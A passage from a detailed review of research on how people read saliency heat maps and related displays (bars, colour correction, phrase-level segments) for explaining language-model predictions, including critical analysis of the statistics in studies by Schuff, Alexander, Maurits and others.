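| Length, 5 or 8 random letters | 31 | 86% | 88% | 75% |
| Length, English words of 5 or 8 letters | 20 | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Letter height (such as "o" or "b") | 32 | 97% | 91% | 68% |
| Width, with equal numbers of letters | 20 | 98% | – | 91% |
| Number of letters, with equal widths | 19 | 98% | – | 98% |

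With random letters, participants made mistakes in 25% of trials when length and font size conflicted, compared with 14% when the two agreed. With English words, the error rates were 13% and 1%. The bias mattered mainly when the font sizes were very close. Alexander and colleagues conclude that people judge font size better than conventional wisdom suggests.

People who chose the word with the larger area would have been wrong nearly every time, because a five-letter word in a 21-pixel font covers about a third less area than an eight-letter word in a 20-pixel font. Alexander and colleagues similarly point out that raising the font-size difference from one pixel to two hardly changes the comparison of areas, yet accuracy in the conflict trials rose from 75% to 91%.

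The results for random letters also allow a rough estimate of how much three extra letters count. Let $P$ be the probability of choosing the word with the larger font and $d$ the difference in pixels. A simple model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,d \pm b$$

with a plus sign if the longer word has the larger font and a minus sign if the shorter one does. For a difference of one pixel, the accuracies of 86.0% and 75.3% give $a \approx 1.46$ and $b \approx 0.35$. The three extra letters thus count for about as much as a quarter of a pixel, or roughly 1% of the font size. The model also predicts that people will choose the longer of two words in the same font size 59% of the time, which is what happened. It fits less well for words of equal length, where it predicts 81% correct answers and participants gave 88%.

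Finding the largest word in the whole cloud was harder. The correct word was 5% larger than either one or four near misses. With four near misses, 43% of answers were wrong when the near misses were longer than the correct word, compared with 17% when they were shorter. This task is closer to what a developer does when scanning a heat map for the most important word. The result suggests that a small bias in comparing two words can matter more when there are several close competitors.

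These experiments all test whether one aspect of a word's size, such as its width, interferes with judgements of another, its font size. On a heat map, size would have to interfere with judgements of colour, which is a bigger step. The bias from letter height, the strongest in the table, has no direct counterpart on a heat map because the coloured background is equally high behind "o" and "b".

An experiment by Bateman and colleagues is closer to the heat-map task in one respect, because its participants chose the words that seemed most important. Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017) summarise it in a review of research on word clouds in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*. Of the eight visual features tested, font size, font weight, colour hue and colour intensity worked best for showing importance. The number of letters, the width of the word and its area were also tested but worked less well. In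 the heat-map ratings, too, colour had a strong effect and length a weak one.

### Width or number of letters?

"Little" and "common" both have six letters, but "common" is much wider in most fonts. Alexander and colleagues used such differences to test whether the bias comes from a word's width or its number of letters.

In one experiment, both words always had eight letters but their widths differed by ten pixels. Accuracy fell from 98% to 91% when the narrower word had the larger font. In another, the words were equally wide but one had three more letters, and this difference did not affect accuracy. Alexander and colleagues conclude that width matters more than the number of letters. This supports the area explanation, because a wider word on a heat map has a larger background however many letters it contains.

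However, the second experiment is weak evidence that the number of letters has no effect. Participants were right at least 98% of the time in every condition, so there was hardly any room for a bias to appear. Even the difference in font size, which they were asked to judge, had no significant effect on their accuracy (p = 0.23).

To remove the bias, Alexander and colleagues put each word in a coloured box, padded so that all words in the same font size had equally wide boxes. A larger box then always meant a larger font. With 20 participants, accuracy at the smallest difference in font size was 91%, whether word length and font size agreed or conflicted. The participants knew that the boxes were proportional to the font size, so they may have compared the boxes and paid little attention to the words. Alexander and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and admit that the clouds look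 worse.

The same padding could test the area explanation on a heat map. "Great" could appear in the same shade on every map, with a background five characters wide on some and 13 on others. The wider background should raise the word's rating if area causes the word-length effect, and make no difference if the number of letters does.

### What happened when area showed the frequency

If people naturally read the area of a word, a word cloud that uses area to show frequency should be easier to understand than one that uses font size. *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds* (Maurits, Boers and Knevel) tested this in an online survey of 234 people, most of them rheumatologists, academic lawyers or epidemiologists.

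Each cloud contained five Dutch words in a monospaced font. The survey gave the frequency of the middle word as 60 and asked participants to estimate the frequencies of the other four. Nobody was told whether font size or area showed the frequency. Maurits and colleagues fitted a line to each person's estimates. A slope of 1 would mean the estimates rose as fast as the true frequencies.

The typical slope was about 1.2 with font size and 0.35 with area (converted from the logarithms in the paper). Scaling by area therefore made people greatly underestimate the differences between words.

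The hardest cloud shows why. Its words got longer as they got more frequent, so most of the extra area came from extra letters. If $q$ is a word's frequency and $n$ its number of letters, its font size has to be proportional to $\sqrt{q/n}$ for its area to be proportional to $q$. This gives the following sizes relative to the shortest word:

| Letters | Frequency | Area | Font size |
|---|---|---|---|
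| 2 | 18 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 39 | 2.2 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 60 | 3.3 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 81 | 4.5 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 102 | 5.7 | 1.06 |

The longest word had almost six times the area of the shortest, but its letters were only 6% taller. According to Maurits and colleagues, 142 respondents reported no difference in frequency between the words. These respondents evidently looked at letter size and ignored word length. Their number is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere counts only 14 answers with a slope of exactly zero.

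Word length had some effect. In the clouds scaled by font size, the typical slope rose from about 1.1 when all words had five letters to about 1.35 when the more frequent words were also longer. The area explanation predicts a bias in this direction, but the bias was modest. If readers had judged by area, the slope would have been 2 for five-letter words whose frequencies doubled from one word to the next, because doubling the font size quadruples the area.

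The survey may understate how much area matters in an ordinary word cloud. Maurits and colleagues point out that all the words were horizontal and sorted by size, which made letter heights easy to compare. On a heat map, all the text has the same height, so readers must rely on colour to judge the score.

### Do larger patches look redder?

The size of a patch can affect its apparent colour. Maurits and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues (2011) on this effect when arguing that the varied colours in their word clouds are unlikely to have affected the comparison between font size and area. The effect matters for heat maps if it is large enough at the size of a word. A word's background is only a few millimetres high, and black letters cover part of it, so findings from large, plain patches may not apply.

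In the rating experiments, the word-length effect in the English reviews was about as large as the effect of a 0.07 difference in score. If colour appearance explained all of it, a patch eight characters wide with a saturation of 0.50 would have to look like a very narrow patch with a saturation of 0.57. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to adjust the colour of one patch until it matches the other, without mentioning importance or a model.

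Colours might also be harder to tell apart in small patches than in large ones. A reader who is unsure of a short word's shade may choose a rating near the middle of the scale. Short words in deep red would then be rated too low, and those in pale red too high. If colours are assigned at random, these errors would roughly cancel out, so they can't easily explain why short words get lower ratings on average.

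### Surrounding colours

A patch can also look different depending on what surrounds it. A medium pink tends to look paler next to a deep red than next to white, an effect called simultaneous contrast. This might help explain why Jacovi and colleagues found that people tended to rate a word lower when an unrelated neighbour was darker.

But simultaneous contrast does not depend on grammar. It should make "York" look paler next to a dark "New", whereas with random colours, a dark "New" tended to raise the rating of "York". Contrast should also be equally strong whether the neighbour is on the left or the right, but the evidence for an effect was much stronger for left neighbours. The ratings alone can't show whether any of the neighbour effects arise in colour perception. Neighbour effects can't explain the effect of word length either, because with random colours, short and long words had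 dark neighbours equally often.

The page background also affects how people read colours. *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* reports that people tend to assume that darker colours mean larger quantities and, if the colours seem to vary in opacity, that more opaque colours do too. The two assumptions agree on a light background but conflict on a dark one, where the assumption about opacity can override the one about darkness.

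The maps in the rating experiments went from white to red on a white page, so the strongest red was both the darkest and the most opaque colour. This may be one reason why participants understood the colours so well. Readers may not understand a heat map as well in dark mode. These findings show which end of a colour scale people read as "more", but not whether a wide patch looks stronger than a narrow one.

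### Saliency maps over images

The design of a saliency map also affects how people judge images. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, 90 participants looked at saliency maps of photographs and selected those that captured an object (such as a polar bear) well. One group saw heat maps, another saw contour lines, and a third saw masks showing only which parts of the image were above a threshold.

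Each trial offered nine versions of the same map. Participants accepted more versions as the true overlap between map and object increased, and the number rose about twice as fast with heat maps and contours as with masks. People seem to use the extra information about strength, for instance to disregard weakly coloured regions around the object. Contours with five levels worked about as well as continuous colour. A word-level map with a few clearly different shades might therefore work nearly as well as one with continuous shading, though this would need testing on text.

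Participants were also more likely to accept maps that covered too much area than maps that covered too little. Area clearly matters in this task, because participants had to judge whether the coloured region fitted the object. A word's background always fits the word exactly, so the result is weak evidence on whether readers would mistake a wider background for a stronger score.

### Eye movements in marked text

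If coloured words attract the eye, a wide background might get more attention and so seem more important. Eye-movement studies show that marks can affect where people look, but they do not test whether the size of the marked area matters.

Huth, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements*, gave twelve people short texts about animals, with about half of the facts highlighted, marked with icons or left plain. Participants spent a larger share of their reading time looking at highlights than at icons. They felt more rushed with highlights than in the other conditions, and how well they remembered the facts did not differ significantly between conditions.

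Huth and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Chi and colleagues, in which highlighted areas drew readers' attention whether or not they were important. About half of the fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, fell in those areas. In another study they describe, readers also paid attention to important words that were not highlighted. Both findings are relevant to heat maps, where a reader has to process a word's colour and meaning at the same time.

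In *Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026), Hu, Stokes and colleagues tracked the eyes of six people as they read articles with small charts or coloured circles inside the text. Eye movements between lines and between columns, which can be a sign of rereading, increased by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. The rate of vertical movements rose for three readers and fell for the other three. Comprehension did not detectably differ. With so few readers and different articles in each condition, the study can suggest ideas for larger experiments but can't establish an effect.

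An eye-tracking study of heat maps could record how long people look at each word before they rate it. If long words get higher ratings only when people look at them for longer, attention would explain the ratings better than area. The study would again need to pad the backgrounds, because people may look longer at a long word just to read it.

### The rise to eight letters and the fall after it

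Coloured area is a plausible explanation for the rise. People confuse coloured area with quantity in tagged text, a word's width influences judgements of its font size, and the word-length effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars. Word length also has small effects on both font-size judgements and heat-map ratings. There is no experiment in which only the coloured area changes.

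The fall is a different matter, because the area keeps growing. People may well be less sensitive to an extra letter in a long word than in a short one. Suppose that ratings rise with the logarithm of area, so that every doubling has the same effect. If going from one letter to eight, which is three doublings, raises a rating by 0.6 on the latent scale, then going from eight letters to 13 should raise it by another

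$$0.6 \times \frac{\log_2(13/8)}{3} \approx 0.14$$

The curve would flatten but not fall. The same is true if people estimate area by adding width and height instead of multiplying them, since a longer word still has a larger total. Something else must therefore cause the fall, and its effect must be strong enough to outweigh the growing area.

Part of the fall may come from sparse data. Short reviews contain few very long words, so there are fewer ratings at that end of the curve, and heavy smoothing might make the curve turn down where the ratings only level off. Long words also tend to be rare, and the strong interaction between length and frequency suggests that a word's familiarity changes how its length affects the rating.

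The German curve levelled off at about 15 characters, which also suggests that familiar word lengths explain the difference between the two languages better than coloured area does. If the turning point came from a limit on how people see coloured areas, we would expect it at about the same width in both languages, as long as the text was displayed at the same size.

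## Bar charts and corrected colours: do other displays remove the distortion?

If longer words get higher ratings because they have more red behind them, a designer could show the score as a bar instead of a background colour, or adjust the colours to compensate. Schuff and colleagues tried both, alongside ordinary heat maps, in their study with integrated-gradients scores. Bars removed the effect of word length but left other distortions in place. The corrected colours seem to have added distortions, and there is only weak evidence that they removed one.

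### A bar for every word

In the bar display, each word has a bar whose height shows its saliency score. All bars are equally wide, so "unpretentious" and "great" get the same amount of colour when their scores are equal. The bars are also drawn in a separate area from the text.

The bottom of this area stands for 0 and the top for 1, which gives readers fixed reference points that a heat map lacks. Schuff and colleagues therefore expected bars to reduce the effects of both saliency rank and word length.

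Separating the score from the word also forces readers to look back and forth between the two. The medical experts in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* found bars less helpful than coloured backgrounds.

### How the colour correction works

Colour correction keeps the heat map but darkens words that readers are likely to underrate and lightens those they are likely to overrate. The predictions of under- and overrating come from the ordinal GAMM that Schuff and colleagues had fitted to ratings of randomly coloured English reviews.

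The correction compares two predictions from this model, both on the latent scale. The first, $p$, is the predicted rating of the word as it currently appears, given its colour, length, sentiment and so on. The second, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is the predicted rating of an imaginary reference word that has the original saliency score. The predicted distortion, which Schuff and colleagues call bias, is the difference:

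$$b = p - p_{\text{ref}}$$

If $b$ is positive, the model expects readers to overrate the word compared with the reference word, so the colour should become paler. If $b$ is negative, it should become darker. The algorithm does this in $n$ rounds. In round $k$, it goes through the words of the sentence one after another and changes each word's displayed score $s$ to

$$s - \alpha\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^2 \operatorname{sgn}(b)$$

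Here $\alpha$ is the size of the first step, and $\operatorname{sgn}(b)$ is 1 if $b$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. Only the direction of a step depends on $b$, so a tiny predicted distortion shifts a word's colour as much as a large one. The steps get smaller each round, which lets the colours settle. In a 100-round example from Schuff and colleagues, with the text "many thanks 2scompany ...", the correction made "thanks" paler and everything else darker, including the dots.

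The algorithm needs repeated rounds because saliency rank depends on all the colours in the sentence. Darkening one word can push another from first to second place and lower that word's predicted rating. For any other factor, the algorithm could work out the right colour for each word separately.

The rating model has no constant or slope for a new reader, so Schuff and colleagues average every prediction over all 7,500 combinations of the 50 participants and 150 sentences. On the latent scale, this gives the same result as one prediction for an average participant and an average sentence, because the model adds the constants and slopes.

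The correction is designed for an average reader, but participants differed greatly in how strongly they responded to colour. Suppose two readers both overrate a word by the predicted amount, but one responds to colour half as strongly as average and the other twice as strongly. Making the word paler removes only half of the distortion for the first reader and causes the second to underrate the word.

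### Two rounds with invented numbers

In this example, the two-word review "friendly staff" has scores of 0.60 and 0.55. All the numbers are made up, including the rating model. The predicted rating is 10 times the displayed score, plus 0.8 for "friendly" or minus 0.2 for "staff", plus 0.3 for whichever word is currently darker. The prediction for the reference word is 10 times the original score, which gives 6.0 for "friendly" and 5.5 for "staff". With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the steps are 0.1 in the first round and 0.081 in the second.

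| Round | Word | Displayed score | $p$ | $p_{\text{ref}}$ | $b$ | New displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | friendly | 0.600 | 7.1 | 6.0 | +1.1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | staff | 0.550 | 5.6 | 5.5 | +0.1 | 0.450 |
| 2 | friendly | 0.500 | 6.1 | 6.0 | +0.1 | 0.419 |
| 2 | staff | 0.450 | 4.6 | 5.5 | −0.9 | 0.531 |

On the original map, $b$ for "staff" is −0.2, so the word should become darker. But the algorithm changes "friendly" first, which leaves "staff" as the darker word. "Staff" therefore gains the extra 0.3, which raises its $b$ to +0.1 and makes it paler instead. The second round reverses most of this. After ten rounds, "friendly" ends at 0.52 and "staff" at 0.54.

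The corrected map now shows "staff" as slightly darker, although "friendly" has the higher score. This display is right for a reader with exactly the predicted distortions. But anyone who compares the two shades carefully or takes the colours as scores will wrongly conclude that "staff" scored higher, and software that reads scores from the colours will rank the words incorrectly. Schuff and colleagues do not report how often the correction reverses the ranking of two words in their sentences.

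### A reference word of 24.6 letters

The choice of reference word affects how dark the whole map becomes. Schuff and colleagues give the example of an eight-letter word that forms a sentence by itself. The model predicts very high ratings for such a word, so almost every real word would seem underrated by comparison and have to become much darker.

To find a more neutral reference, they drew 10,001 random combinations of features from the ranges in their data. They predicted a rating for each combination at a saliency score of 0.5 and chose the one with the median prediction. Schuff's dissertation lists its features:

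- a length of 24.6 characters, in a sentence of 4.1 words
- position 1.08 in the sentence, and place 129.7 in the session
- a capital first letter, and a grammatical role used mainly for parts of names
- strongly negative sentiment (−0.78)
- a relative frequency of 0.04
- a saliency rank of 0.11

The reference word has a fractional length, so no such word could exist. Schuff and colleagues accept this but argue that it doesn't matter, because the reference is only an arbitrary, neutral point of comparison. The fractional length is harmless, but other features of the reference word are more of a problem.

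The reference word is 24.6 characters long, but the fitted data only include lengths shorter than 20 characters, so the prediction for this word is an extrapolation. The random combinations covered lengths from 1 to 37 characters. If all lengths in this range were equally likely, nearly half of the combinations also fell outside the fitted data.

The median is also computed over random combinations that hardly ever occur. Real reviews contain many short words and almost no 30-letter ones, so the median prediction can be far too high or too low for typical words.

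The rank of 0.11 is impossible in a sentence of about four words, where even the strongest colour has a rank of 1/4. It also stays the same for every score, so the correction compares a pale word, which is usually near the bottom of its own sentence, with an equally pale word near the top of another. Because lower-ranked words get lower ratings, the model will tend to treat pale words as underrated, and the correction will darken them.

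### Three displays compared

The table shows the p-values for each display, with those below 0.05 in bold.

| Factor | Heat map | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |
| Word length | **< 0.0001** | 0.38 | **0.021** |
| Saliency rank | **0.0002** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |
| Word frequency | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |
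| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.90 | **< 0.0001** |
| Sentiment polarity | 0.063 | 0.051 | **0.0020** |
| Capitalisation | 0.43 | 0.45 | **0.025** |
| Display index | 0.26 | **0.025** | 0.64 |
| Word position | 0.98 | **0.017** | 0.96 |
| Grammatical role | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Order of the three displays | **0.0044** | 0.56 | **< 0.0001** |

Of the nine factors other than the score and the order of the displays, three significantly affect ratings of the plain heat map, four affect ratings of bars and six affect ratings of corrected colours. These counts are crude, since with 27 tests we would expect one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. But they don't support the idea that either alternative reduces distortion in general.

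#### Bars

The bar display removed the effect of word length, which was its designers' main aim. The fitting procedure flattened the word-length curve completely, with 0.0009 effective degrees of freedom. The plain heat map showed a clear effect with about as many ratings from the same people, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the flat curve.

A direct test of the difference would be stronger evidence. Schuff and colleagues plot the difference between bars and heat maps at each word length and mark where it is significant. But these plots seem to include the overall difference in ratings between the displays, so a marked region may only show that bars get lower ratings at every length.

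Ratings of bars were lower overall, by 0.60 on the latent scale (standard error 0.16). With this study's thresholds, that lowers the expected rating of a word in the middle of the scale from about 4.0 to 3.6. This uniform shift would matter to someone comparing a bar chart from one tool with a heat map from another, although it is not a distortion.

Apart from this shift, ratings rose with the score in much the same way on both displays, which Schuff and colleagues call remarkable given how different the displays are. Readers therefore seem to lose little information about the score when bars replace colours.

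The evidence for an effect of saliency rank was stronger with bars than with heat maps (F = 6.6 compared with 2.1), perhaps because the heights of adjacent bars are easy to compare.

Ratings of bars also varied with display index and word position, effects that did not appear with the plain heat map. Ratings of bars started high and fell during the session. These may be chance findings, because both p-values are only moderately low and the curves for display index did not differ significantly between bars and heat maps.

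#### Corrected colours

Corrected maps were rated 1.11 higher on the latent scale than plain heat maps (standard error 0.25). For a word in the middle of the scale, this raises the expected rating from about 4.0 to 4.75. The increase suggests that the correction darkened words far more than it lightened them. With a neutral reference word, it would have darkened some words and lightened others, with little change on average.

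Schuff and colleagues do not state explicitly whether their analysis used a word's original score or its corrected one. The test is meaningful only with the original score, because a correction changes which colours people see but not how they react to a given colour. Even if the method works perfectly, a long word and a short word in the same corrected shade should still get different ratings. The results suggest that they used the original score, because the higher ratings are concentrated among words with low scores, as we would expect if the correction darkened pale words.

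If so, the correction also made the maps less informative. When pale words get higher ratings and dark words do not, the gap between unimportant and important words shrinks. The constant rank of the reference word would narrow this gap, but rank has too small an effect to explain all of the narrowing. The axis of the plot comparing the two displays extends to 5 units, about half the distance that colour covered in the English experiment.

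Word length still affected the ratings. Schuff and colleagues describe the new curve as different from the one for plain heat maps but equally distorting. The statistical evidence for this curve is weaker (p = 0.021, F = 1.4 compared with 4.2 for the plain heat map), so the correction may have reduced the effect, but unlike bar charts, it clearly did not remove it.

The new effects of sentence length and sentiment are better supported, and there is a simple way in which a correction can create them. Let $h$ be the distortion that the model predicts for a word, and $h'$ the distortion that new readers actually have, both on the latent scale. Suppose that ratings rise by 10 units as the score goes from 0 to 1. The correction then lowers the displayed score by $h/10$, and the expected position on the latent scale becomes

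$$10\left(s - \frac{h}{10}\right) + h' = 10s + (h' - h)$$

If $h'$ equals $h$, the two cancel and only the score matters. But if the new readers do not have the distortion, $h'$ is 0 and the corrected map produces a distortion of $-h$, as large as the one it was meant to remove and in the opposite direction.

This explanation fits the results for sentence length. In the earlier English experiment, readers gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, so the correction darkens those words. In the new study, sentence length had no clear effect on ratings of plain heat maps, so the extra colour had no bias to cancel and would have raised the ratings of words in long sentences. One could check this by seeing whether ratings with corrected colours rise with sentence length.

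The correction also uses all factors in the model, including those whose estimated effects may be only noise. Capitalisation had no significant effect in the English experiment, so the correction probably changed the colours of capitalised words without good reason, and readers then rated them differently from other words with the same score.

The correction also leaves out the influence of neighbouring colours, which Jacovi and colleagues studied only later. Changing every colour in a sentence changes that influence in ways the rating model can't predict.

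A fairer test would correct only for word length, the one distortion that appeared in all five data sets, and would use an ordinary reference word, such as a five-letter word in lower case. For sentiment, Schuff and colleagues suspect that the distortion varies too much between readers for one correction to suit everyone. They propose estimating each reader's constant and slope while that reader uses the display.

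### Removed from the prediction, not from the ratings

Schuff and colleagues illustrate the correction with 18 short reviews and state how much of the bias it removed from each. The figures range from 76.3% for "Rubbish" to 100% for several, including "Horrible service .". The calculation involved no readers, so the figures don't measure how well the correction worked for them.

The bias in these figures is $b$, the difference between two predictions. The algorithm changes the colours until $b$ is close to zero, and the percentage measures how close it got. Both steps use the same rating model, so a model that was completely wrong about readers could produce equally high percentages.

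The figures show that the algorithm usually reaches its own target. The one-word review "Rubbish" gives a clue about when it fails. No other words could affect its rank, so the remaining 24% must be cases where the colour reached the end of the scale or the algorithm ran out of steps. If the model predicts that readers will underrate a word that is already pure red, the algorithm can't make it any darker.

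The ratings of the 60 participants test whether the correction works for readers. The model predicted that the correction would remove most of the distortion from sentence length, but sentence length had a strong effect on the ratings when the correction was applied and no detectable effect without it.

### Did corrected colours stop the drift in ratings?

Schuff and colleagues consider colour correction successful in dealing with the effect of display index. In the English experiment with random colours, ratings rose throughout the session. The correction can compensate by making colours darker early on, and with corrected colours the curve for display index was almost perfectly flat.

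A flat curve is an improvement only if the curve for plain heat maps was not flat. That curve rises in the plot, but the p-value for the rise is 0.26, so the data are compatible with no drift on the plain heat maps in this study. Schuff and colleagues discuss the shapes of the curves without mentioning this p-value, which appears only in the full table of coefficients.

The design also made drift hard to measure. Schuff and colleagues balanced the order of the displays across participants, which suggests that each of the three displays had its own block. If so, participants saw corrected colours only at positions 1 to 50 if they started with them, or only at positions 101 to 150 if they finished with them.

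The order of the displays can therefore account for part of any drift, and the effect of order was significant for corrected colours (p < 0.0001). People may also have carried habits from one display to the next, for instance by rating colours differently after 50 bar charts.

A clearer test would be to show 150 plain heat maps to one group and 150 corrected ones to another, with the sentences in a new random order for each person. If ratings rose in the first group and stayed level in the second, the correction would have worked.

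### Predicting a model with bars or heat maps

A later experiment in Schuff's dissertation compared bar charts and heat maps in a more practical task. Its 200 participants tried to predict the output of a simple sentiment classifier, which looked up a positive or negative value for each word and added the values. The displayed scores were faithful because they were the values the classifier used.

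The classifier also made mistakes that people could learn to expect. For example, it did not account for negation, so it labelled "I don't like this restaurant very much!" as positive. Participants studied 20 examples, half of them misclassified, and then predicted the classifier's answers for new sentences. Different groups saw heat maps, bars or no explanation, and some could also enter their own sentences. Two further groups saw no explanation and worked with a classifier that had random noise added to its word values.

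The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many answers people predicted correctly (p = 0.24). Compared with no explanation, the estimated gain was 4 percentage points for bars and 5 for heat maps, each with a standard error of about 3. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of either display, but the results don't suggest that one is much better than the other.

The displays did differ in how people felt about the classifier. Participants rated six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who did not test their own sentences, ratings were about 0.3 points higher with heat maps than with bars (p = 0.01). Heat maps thus made the classifier seem more predictable without measurably improving people's predictions. Among those who did test their own sentences, the estimates show no such increase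 in ratings.

People who saw heat maps also trusted the classifier less than those who saw bars (p = 0.005) or no explanation (p = 0.004). Their lower trust may not be a disadvantage, since the classifier was wrong in half of the examples. Across all groups, people who trusted the classifier more tended to predict its answers less accurately.

Schuff suggests that bars may lead readers to underestimate importance. He cites Newman and Scholl, who found that people who see an average drawn as a bar consider values inside the bar more likely than values equally far above it. Following work by Kang and colleagues, he now recommends filling the rest of the drawing area with a second colour, so that every word has a full-height column divided at its score. Neither of his experiments with bars included this version. The link to saliency scores is also speculative, because Newman and Scholl's participants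 judged how likely data values were, not how important a word was.

The prediction task provides little evidence about whether the word-length distortion matters in practice. To discover that the classifier ignores negation, a participant has to notice that "don't" had no influence on the answer. A shift of a third of a point between two words with similar scores would hardly interfere with noticing this.

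## Heat maps in use: medical experts, phrase-level highlights and language-model tools

Medical experts who sorted research abstracts found bars less helpful than coloured backgrounds, although bars had removed the word-length effect in Schuff and colleagues' experiment. People may read a display accurately and still find it tiresome to use. Researchers who study heat maps in use mostly ask people what they like or record their decisions, and rarely test whether people read the scores correctly from the colours.

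### Five medical experts

The experts in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* worked on Epistemonikos, a website where doctors look up medical research. Five of them, from different specialties, each classified 200 articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. They could see the type a language model had predicted and its probability.

Three of the four displays also marked words in the abstract according to the model's attention weights, numbers that control how strongly the model combines information from different tokens. One shaded the background of important words, another darkened their letters, and the third drew a horizontal bar under each word. The fourth display was plain text. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the marked words had been from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages given in the paper.

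| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trials | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trials | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

Bars did worst for every type, but all of these averages are below the middle of the scale. Ratings of the model's predicted probability averaged above 4 with every display. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain predictions at all, so the marked words may have been unhelpful however well the display showed them.

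The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about workload. Lower scores are better in all three rows.

| | No marks | Background colour | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Effort | 49.7 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

Plain text caused the least frustration, perhaps because the experts were used to it.

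With five people, these differences are very uncertain. The difference in effort between bars and background colour is 14 points, with a standard error of about 17 if each expert filled in the questionnaire once per display. Comparing each expert's answers across the two displays might be more precise, but the paper reports no such test.

The helpfulness ratings look more solid, because there are 1,000 of them. But they still come from five people, and an expert who dislikes bars will probably rate them low 50 times in a row. Suppose that all five preferred background colour to bars. If doctors in general had no preference, five would still agree with each other, one way or the other, with a probability of

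$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

or about 6%. In a second phase, the experts could choose their own display or switch it off, but the paper does not say how many chose which.

Schuff and colleagues removed the word-length effect with vertical bars that all stood on the same baseline. The medical experts instead saw horizontal bars that each began under a different word, which makes their lengths harder to compare.

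A bar under a word also has limited room. If a full bar is as wide as its word, a score of 0.5 produces a bar 6.5 characters long under "unpretentious" and 2.5 under "great", which brings the word-length problem back. If all bars use the same scale, a full bar has to be short enough to fit under a word like "of", or it will run into the next word.

The medical study is therefore weak evidence against bars in general and no evidence about how accurately people read them. It does suggest that doctors may switch off a display they find frustrating, even if they can read it accurately.

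### Scores for phrases and longer segments

Some tools keep the coloured background but give one score to a whole phrase. Both words in "New York" then have the same colour, which avoids the problem that the colour of "New" may change how readers rate "York".

Grouping words into phrases can also change which part of the text looks most important. Suppose that a model's output rises by 0.6 if "headquartered" is in the text, and by 1 if "New" and "York" are both there. SHAP gives 0.6 to "headquartered" and 0.5 each to "New" and "York", so "headquartered" is the darkest word. If "New York" counts as one segment, it gets 1 and becomes the darkest part of the map. The scores add up to 1.6 either way, but few readers of the word-level map would name the city as the main influence.

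Using segments also reduces computation. A text with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible combinations of kept and removed parts, which is about a million for 20 words but only 64 for six segments.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people mark their own segments of the input text. The tool removes different combinations of segments, collects ten answers from the model for each combination, and estimates SHAP scores from how often the answers meet a condition, such as containing "no".

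In their example, a model advises a customer who doesn't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences picked out the two relevant sentences, but the user wanted to know whether the model had used the detail that tartare was the only dish. When the user made "signature and only dish" a separate segment, it got a high score, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The tool measures fidelity by removing or adding the highest-scoring segments first and tracking how quickly the model's answer changes. Boyle and colleagues admit that this is somewhat circular, since the scores also come from removing text.

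They tested the tool in two stages. First, six people with machine-learning experience and four without it used the tool to make explanations for five kinds of task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced group rated its ease of use at 5.0 and the others at 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model (5.8 and 6.3, respectively).

Four machine-learning experts then compared these explanations with two made by software alone. One came from PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that groups words automatically. The other came from MExGen, the method proposed in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024). The experts chose the most helpful explanation in each of ten sets of three.

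| Task | Human-made segments | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in prompts | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Questions about long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| All tasks | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Four judges with ten sets each make at most 40 choices, so the 8% for PartitionSHAP is about three choices. The overall preference for human-made segments is probably real for these judges, but the rows for single tasks are based on very few choices.

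The judges chose the explanation that best informed them about the model's logic and whether it was correct, but nobody asked them how important a particular segment seemed. They may have preferred the human-made maps because the segments followed natural phrases, which would make a map pleasant to read without making its scores clearer.

MExGen starts with large sections of text and subdivides only the highest-scoring ones. Boyle and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss an important phrase in a section with a low overall score. The user study of MExGen measured perceived faithfulness, or how well participants thought a method explained the model. Participants considered one way of turning changes in the generated text into numbers more faithful than another, although the automated tests had not found this difference. Perceived faithfulness is therefore a poor substitute for actual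 faithfulness, and it doesn't show how people read the colours.

Phrase-level scores could make the length problem worse. In a monospaced font, "signature and only dish" has 4.6 times the coloured area of "steak" at the same score. The rating experiments covered only single words, so it is uncertain whether readers would overrate the longer phrase.

**Methods that favour long spans.** Other researchers train a second model to find the important spans. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, did this for a model that classifies DNA sequences, which they treat as a kind of text. Their second model gives each token a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and part of its training penalises differences between neighbours:

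$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i |m_i - m_{i+1}|$$

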